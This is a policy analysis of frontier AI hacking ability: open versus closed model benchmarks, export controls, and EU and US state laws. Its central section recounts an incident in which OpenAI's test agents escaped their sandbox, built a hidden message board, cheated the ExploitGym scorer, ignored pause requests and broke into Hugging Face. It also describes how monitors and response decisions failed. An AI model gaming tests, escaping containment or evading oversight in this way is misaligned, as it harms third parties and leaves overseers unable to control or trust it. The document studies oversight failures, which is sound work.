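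Models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. If a model completes each step of an attack 98% of the time, it completes all 32 steps about 52% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes them all only about 3% of the time.

However, dualuse, which tests models on flaws its own researchers found, reports that the older open model GLM-5.1 beat the closed Opus 4.6 across ten private scenarios, including an account takeover at a large American bank. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but private scenarios are harder for a developer to train for.

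The lag is also measured against older closed models, so it doesn't show how soon open models will match the newest one. CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

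### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Evidence from the next two open models partly answers the question. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI tested it jointly (CAISI, 2026). Some figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | Average steps on The Last Ones |
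|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 flaws | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 flaws | 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 flaws on average | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 AISI had earlier reported for Opus 4.6, released about five months before it. Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, since Mythos Preview had already produced full exploits in the spring. CAISI calls these results preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

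A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder suggests this could explain the uneven results, because Fable 5's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would have taught K3 little about exploits. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its dangerous skills to open models. But this is speculation, and the accusation remains unproven.

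GLM-5.3 did much better at exploits. MindStudio, a software company, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but well below the 69% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview on what appears to be the same benchmark. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without producing one full exploit, so GLM-5.3's score alone doesn't show how many flaws it can turn into complete attacks.

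Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests open-weight models lag closed ones by around eight months on long attacks, although it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable.

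Irregular also found a problem with a separate test, in which models looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3's training data apparently included much of the original code. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for an answer the model had already reached. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

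A model that remembers the original can compare it with the altered version and see what the testers changed. This doesn't help with an unknown flaw in real software, because the flaw is already in the original. The test may therefore have made GLM-5.3 look better at finding new flaws than it is. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it's unclear whether correcting for memory would lengthen or shorten the lag. The 13 attacks were part of a separate test, and the 80% figure doesn't apply to them.

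### What a better scaffold would do to the lag

On short tasks, a good scaffold may already improve performance more than a new model does. CyberGym tests whether a system can reproduce known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, which Axios reports was higher than Fable 5 or Sol. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, says that the older GLM-5.2 scored 93.63% inside the company's own system, which turns its attack specialists' methods into fixed workflows. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 raised the score only to 95.02%. NSFOCUS is advertising a product, and it is hard to tell models apart when scores are this close to 100%. But if the figures are right, the scaffold more than made up for GLM-5.2 being the weaker model.

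Similar evidence comes from real software. APNIC (2026) published an account of a researcher who used his own open-source scaffold and several models, including GLM-5.1, to find new flaws. AISLE's cheap scanner, described earlier, also found real flaws using a small model.

The effect on long attacks is harder to predict, because AISI can't tell whether an open model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of the plan. If it loses track, a scaffold could help a great deal by keeping notes, checking each step and retrying after a failure. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps and a second attempt is independent of the first, allowing one retry per step raises the rate to 99%. The chance of completing all 32 steps then rises from about 3% to about 72%.

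One difficult step may stop the model every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An expert could write a tool for that step but would first have to identify it, and a scaffold tuned to one simulated network might be useless on another. Running GLM-5.2 on an unfamiliar network with several general-purpose scaffolds would show how much of its lag they could remove.

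A better scaffold may help closed models as much as open ones, which would leave the lag between them unchanged. For a threshold, however, the important date is when an open model with a good scaffold reaches the level the closed developer tried to restrict, regardless of how far the closed model has advanced by then.

In the published comparisons, the closed models were also tested with their safeguards switched off. An attacker without trusted access has to choose between a stronger closed model that will probably block the work and a weaker open-weight model that won't. For writing exploits, GLM-5.3 may therefore have been more useful to that attacker than Fable 5, even though it scored more than 20 points lower.

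### How Chinese developers and the government responded

By autumn, some Chinese companies had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights. The previous month, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

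On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce also proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. Ding and Anderson say the ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

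The weights of leading general-purpose models would need a licence. By ChinaTalk's account, a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, specialised ability or amount of use.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the first level by 20 October, and only four had reached the second. None of those four came from Z.ai, so the size test would not have covered GLM-5.3 despite its hacking ability. The ranking test might have covered it, but a dangerous model could drop out of the top ten as better ones appear.

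Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the draft would also exempt technology already in the public domain, and that open-source development could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to publish weights before the rules take effect. Most hosted services would remain outside the restrictions, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Licensing officials would need a way to test whether a model with published weights was dangerous, and automatic approval would give them little opportunity to do so.

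### Whether a removed capability stays removed

A developer might reduce a model's hacking ability by training it to refuse, leaving hacking exercises out of the later stages of training, or removing material about attacks from the training data from the start so that the model learns less about them. AISI says users who have the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Ding and Anderson don't specify which methods Tencent and Moonshot used, and they report no test of how well the reductions survive retraining.

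noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is 30 points higher than the one the institutes measured for GLM-5.2. The two scores came from different testers, but the gain is large enough to suggest that post-training can greatly improve a model's modest exploit skills without anyone retraining it from scratch.

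Z.ai has expert staff, a lot of computing power and a collection of practice tasks that most criminal groups lack. GLM-5.2's offensive skills also hadn't been deliberately removed. The result therefore shows that retraining can add a lot of hacking ability, but not that an ordinary attacker could restore what Tencent took out of Hy4. A proper test would give outside experts a copy of the model, a fixed budget and a good scaffold, and measure how much of the missing ability they could recover. The developer would have to run this test before publishing the weights.

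A scaffold might restore some of the ability without retraining. Hy4 can presumably still write code, and a user could give it a debugger and documents about exploitation. Ding and Anderson also report that the new Chinese models are better at defensive work. If that work includes finding flaws, the same skill also helps with the first part of an attack.

Even a permanent reduction affects only the new model. People can keep using their copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so removing skills from K3.1 Pro only denies attackers the additional help it would have given them. That protection could become important if later models would otherwise have been much more dangerous. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk.

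### What users and defenders gain from open weights

Withholding the weights would avoid these problems, but users would lose important benefits. With open weights, they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it staying the same. No company or government can cut off their access, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June.

Open models also tend to be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These estimates use advertised prices. Low prices also help attackers who need many attempts.

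Defenders benefit because open models are less likely to refuse them, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team whose request for a security scan of its own software set off Fable 5's safeguards. Other companies don't want to send their code to an outside provider. SRLabs, a security company, ran a Qwen model with about three billion active parameters on a laptop. On two applications, it produced about as many findings as cloud models that were much larger, but "only with the right scaffolding". The number of findings doesn't show how many were correct, but the result suggests that a small open model can do useful defensive work.

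*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would significantly accelerate the threat. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, just as Z.ai has one in presenting GLM-5.3 as good for defenders. Releasing such a model could also weaken OpenAI's own gate, because of the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

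Most defenders rarely need full exploits, so developers could publish models that are good at defence after carefully testing them for exploit skills, even though the two abilities overlap.

It also matters how much defenders can fix before the weights come out. By 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings from its disclosure programme, and noze reports that 2,383 were still under embargo. Maintainers may have fixed some of those privately, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that two weeks is too short to fix most. Z.ai could have tied the release of the weights to progress on the most serious fixes rather than to a date.

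## The Hugging Face incident: dangerous capability used before any release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. A release gate doesn't apply to such a model, so any rule that could have prevented the break-in would have had to take effect while OpenAI was still training and testing the model.

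### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 known flaws on which Mythos Preview had far outscored Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

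On 8 July containment failed, and agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained access to production systems and private code. They then got full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

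OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board inside the company's network, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on six days of investigation at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

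The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that they found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they kept going because some agents had read online that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

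The outside investigation had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the start in the web version of their report. Both periods leave out May, when the agents began leaving one another messages, so the account of those weeks comes from OpenAI. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which makes the record of the agents' behaviour less reliable.

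### Which rules applied to the models

OpenAI calls the research model Internal Model 1, or IM1, and says it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. IM1 drove the main attack. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI didn't say in its August post how it had rated IM1 or Sol for cybersecurity. But in September it announced that Astra, which it had already said played no part in the attack, was its first Critical model. Neither IM1 nor Sol can therefore have been rated Critical in July. Each was either High, below High or not yet rated. The Preparedness Framework sets very different requirements for these levels.

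| Cybersecurity rating | Duty before outside release | Duty inside the company | Effect on the July tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High, or none yet | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards | None |
| High | Sufficient safeguards | Security controls, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | Depends on whether a test counts as deployment |
| Critical | Sufficient safeguards | Sufficient safeguards throughout development, even with no plan to release | The duty would have covered the tests |

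IM1 may well have had no rating. OpenAI didn't plan to release it, so the framework required an assessment only if the company judged that IM1's agents substantially advanced the frontier.

If IM1 was High, the answer depends on whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework leaves unclear. Running 1,200 agents is large-scale, and counting the test would serve the clause's purpose, because a misaligned agent can damage the company's systems as easily during a test as when an employee is using it. But OpenAI may have complied with the wording of its policy throughout.

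### Whether the threshold, the timing or the scope was at fault

OpenAI required safeguards throughout development only for models at its Critical level, which neither model had officially reached. Yet the agents found unknown flaws and used them against real systems without human direction, which sounds much like the definition of Critical. OpenAI could argue that the agents still fell short, because the definition requires many well-defended critical systems and the agents had help from login details that were already public. OpenAI also wrote its thresholds for disasters much larger than a break-in at one company, so a threshold could suit its purpose and still fail to cover an incident like this.

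The Critical rule seems to work once a model triggers it. When OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra in August, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But the pause came less than a month after the break-in, so OpenAI might have done the same without the rule.

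Running the hacking test earlier probably wouldn't have helped, because the test itself created the danger, but a test of the model's behaviour might have. On 8 May, during training, an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to get forbidden internet access. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to IM1 and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. A developer could look for such a trend and set a limit on it before giving the model a hacking test.

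The largest gap in OpenAI's safeguards was that it didn't monitor these tests, though it already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they would have hidden some of what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because it leaves the score unchanged unless someone stops the run.

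The framework's elicitation rules made this gap more dangerous. They call for testing at the strongest settings but don't require equally strong protection around the test. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. So a scaffold can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Testing a model with the product's scaffold may show how safe the product is, but it reveals little about the risk of running the model in a bare test environment.

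### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents under its existing rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the board was |
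| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

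The response to the June warning is the hardest to attribute to a gap in policy. A monitor worked, and responders found both the test and the message board, but they let the run continue. Extending monitoring to every test wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI also needed a rule about which findings should stop a run and who could restart it.

In July, responders treated the problem as a security fault. They repaired the service, which also erased the board, and the same kind of agents then went back to the same kind of test. The repair did little to stop the model from looking for other flaws, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

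### What many agents could do together

OpenAI says the agents amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone" by pooling their work. Most capability tests measure one agent at a time, so they could underestimate a model for this reason too.

A simple model shows how large the effect might be. Suppose an attack needs k separate discoveries, and an agent has a chance p of making each one. If n agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them makes all k discoveries is

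1 − (1 − p^k)^n.

If they share everything, the group succeeds as long as somebody makes each discovery, and the chance is

(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k.

If a task requires four discoveries and each of a hundred agents has a 5% chance of making each one (all invented figures), the chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 0.06% if they work alone and about 98% if they share their discoveries. A tester who ran a hundred separate attempts would almost certainly see no success.

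The real gain was probably smaller, because the agents didn't cooperate perfectly. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked others' work. Others refused to take part once they saw what the group was doing. Some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents also influenced one another's willingness to break rules. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A test of a single agent could therefore underestimate how readily the model will break rules, as well as what it can do.

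Large numbers of runs also weaken a safeguard that works well on average. Suppose one run in ten would try to break out of a bare test environment, and ChatGPT's scaffold cuts this to one in a thousand. Among 1,200 independent runs, the chance that at least one tries is still about 70%. An agent that succeeds can then tell the others how it broke out.

However, a single agent with a large enough budget and a good memory could also make a hundred attempts at each step and keep what it learned. In the earlier notation, the message board became part of the scaffold s, and pooling the runs raised the budget b, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen either change. The incident doesn't show how much of the result came from having many agents rather than from the extra computation. OpenAI could find out by giving the same tasks and the same total number of tokens to one agent, a group working separately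 and a group with a shared board.

ExploitGym's hardest tasks would be the best place to start. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Any test of this kind would need strong containment, since impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the agents' search for other ways to succeed.

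### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined IM1's weights and paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI now requires staged monitoring for models at Sol's level or above. Detectors read the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, which gives the company a continuing financial reason to narrow the rule.

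Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident with the new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have given staff more than 30 hours to act before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The replay also tested only whether an alert would have gone off, and in June the staff who received an alert let the run continue.

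An incident in September was a fairer test. Containment failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet, but the response was much faster than before. The monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

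OpenAI also began to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines of 29 September that cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practices.

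By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A system called Control Room checks whether a job has permission to keep using a model, and can cut it off within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. OpenAI put the control where models produce their output because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. Developers put release gates on models rather than on customers' scaffolds for much the same reason.

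On 18 November OpenAI described four kinds of protection that overlap so that one can still work when another fails: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. In July, the agents' training had reinforced some of the wrong behaviour, the sandbox had failed, and the production safeguards and monitors weren't running. OpenAI will still have to remove some of the blocking safeguards to test full capability, so those tests will depend more on the other three protections.

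EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from their test environments. If a frontier research model still reaches the internet, the monitoring system automatically pauses the model's work, so on-call staff no longer have to make the kind of decision they got wrong in June.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports a similar failure at Anthropic, whose Claude escaped testing and breached three companies. Anthropic's safety policy differs from OpenAI's, so the wording of one clause in OpenAI's policy doesn't fully explain the problem.

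### Which of the changes bind OpenAI

| Change | Form it takes | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development for Critical models | Preparedness Framework | A standing commitment, but OpenAI can rewrite it |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools | Requirement announced in a company post | An internal rule that OpenAI can change |
| Safety case for every research job that runs agents | Internal requirement, alongside Control Room's checks | Binds staff, though OpenAI approves the cases |
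| Training guidelines of 29 September | Best practices that OpenAI expects to revise | Not binding |
| Safety review before each new stage | Process described in November | Current practice |
| Public reports of misaligned behaviour | Voluntary framework | Not binding |

Control Room is the strongest of the new controls because a researcher in a hurry can't ignore it. But it can't check whether a safety case is sound, so if OpenAI approved a weak one for a dangerous test, Control Room would let the test run.

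OpenAI's voluntary reporting helps outsiders learn about problems after they happen. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September, included six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In November, the company also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

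These assessors will have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This access matters because in May an internal team had seen the warning signs, but the leaders who later needed the information didn't understand them. An assessor who can't talk freely to staff could easily miss similar signs.

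Only an outside authority could stop OpenAI from dropping these changes. California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards. OpenAI has proposed industry standards under which developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before a model passed a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

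OpenAI wants to base those limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. IM1 also had the same perplexity whether its agents worked alone or shared their work through the message board, so the other tests would have to measure the effect of sharing.

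## What the law regulates: the model, the system or the company

A company can change its own safety policy, as OpenAI is doing, but not the laws that apply to it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most powerful AI models. The definitions in these laws determine whether anyone has a legal duty when a new scaffold makes an existing model more dangerous, and all four laws place most duties on whoever trained the model.

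### Models and systems in EU law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for the AI systems that people build with them. The rules for systems depend mainly on what people use them for. For example, software that screens job applicants is high-risk whichever model it runs on. The rules for models depend on capability, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models.

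The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

Companies can show that they meet the systemic-risk rules by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly with these rules in mind. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled.

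### What the Code requires in a test

The Code's safety chapter applies to companies that provide models, and it expressly leaves out AI systems. But it also recognises that a developer should consider the software around the model and the inference compute available to it, as far as it can reasonably foresee them. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns this into two minimum standards for elicitation:

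- The developer must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its risk scenarios.
- It must match the way people are likely to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. This includes products that anyone plans to build with the model, and products already built on similar models if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use.

The weak test in the ARC-AGI-3 example would have failed the second standard because it left out two settings that OpenAI's products already used. The Code also requires enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and suggests that testers should usually have at least 20 working days.

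It doesn't specify how much an attacker would spend on elicitation, but it does require developers protecting their weights from theft to consider a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description for misuse would give testers something definite to match. AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the hardened range was $168, so a group with €1 million could afford several thousand attempts.

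Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published methods with the Code's standard. It records methods such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per question in weapons tests. An attacker who can easily retry and check each result could make many more than five attempts.

### When a developer must test again

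Under the Code, as in OpenAI's framework, a developer must update its risk report when its case for accepting the model's risks may no longer hold. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more inference compute and material changes in how people build the model into systems. If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

This would settle the argument about products like o3-pro if the extra thinking time materially weakened the case for the original model's safety. The company still judges first whether it did, but the Commission can now ask to see its reasoning.

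The Code's six-monthly update also resembles OpenAI's, but one of its exceptions applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. Affordances include access to tools and computing power, so a developer would find it hard to use this exception after a hobbyist's scaffold had given its model a debugger and a larger computing budget. OpenAI's exception refers only to material changes in capabilities, so it would be easier to argue that it still applied.

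A developer can act only on what it knows. The Code requires it to monitor the model inside its own products. For monitoring other uses, the methods the Code lists include watching software repositories and public forums. The developer would probably notice a scaffold on GitHub, but might miss one on a private server.

### The three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became the template for the other two. As Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, the act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not inference after release.

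New York's law originally also required training costs above $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which closely tracks the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

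Anyone who trains a covered model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, smaller developers only have to publish a less demanding report.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the shared template. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them and applies safeguards. The developer must follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

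Under the template, promises like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework become enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. None of the three laws specifies a capability threshold, a scaffold or an inference budget for the tests. A company that promises to test with every leading public scaffold risks a penalty if it misses one. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing, so the penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

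The definitions do account for scaffolds. A developer deploys a model by letting someone else use it or combine it with other software. Harm from such a combination counts as part of a catastrophic risk unless the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar exclusion in SB 53. A developer therefore can't disregard a foreseeable attack just because it relies partly on an outsider's scaffold.

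But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a model to write one exploit and then ran the attack personally, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. If the criminal's scaffold let the model run the whole attack alone, the attack could fall inside the definition, even though the model's weights were the same. The EU Code's definition of cyber risk is broader, because it includes making sophisticated attacks easier for people to carry out.

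### Internal use and incidents under these laws

A model can be a frontier model under the state laws before its release. New York and Illinois require a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. Had these rules applied, they would have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model IM1 if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

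The rules for reporting incidents are weaker. According to the California Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the New York and Illinois texts, an incident must involve death, bodily injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only under the last category, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm from it.

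The EU Code requires a company to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The American reporting deadlines are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 according to a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the final text. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. If the framework never mentioned outside scaffolds, the auditor would have little reason to object if the company hadn't tested any.

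A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make regulations. It could clarify when a new tool or more inference compute makes a model "substantially modified", which triggers a new public report. For now, each large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides this.

### A small firm that rents a model and builds a scaffold

Suppose a firm with six employees rents a frontier model through an API. The model's developer measured its cyber capability at 44, below its threshold of 50. The firm builds a scaffold that raises the score to 64 and sells the combination to security teams in Europe and the three American states. (The numbers are the same as in the earlier example of the hobbyist.)

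Under the EU's AI Act, the firm provides an AI system and the developer provides the model. Finding software flaws isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm doesn't have to measure its product's hacking ability. The developer had to consider such products before releasing the model if it could foresee them. It must also reassess the model if it learns that the firm's scaffold has materially undermined its earlier conclusion about the model. If the firm keeps its method private and the developer doesn't notice, nobody has to test the model and scaffold together.

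The firm could also fine-tune the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 10²⁶ operations, far more than a six-person firm could afford. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so the firm could use one to multiply the model's capability without becoming its provider under this test.

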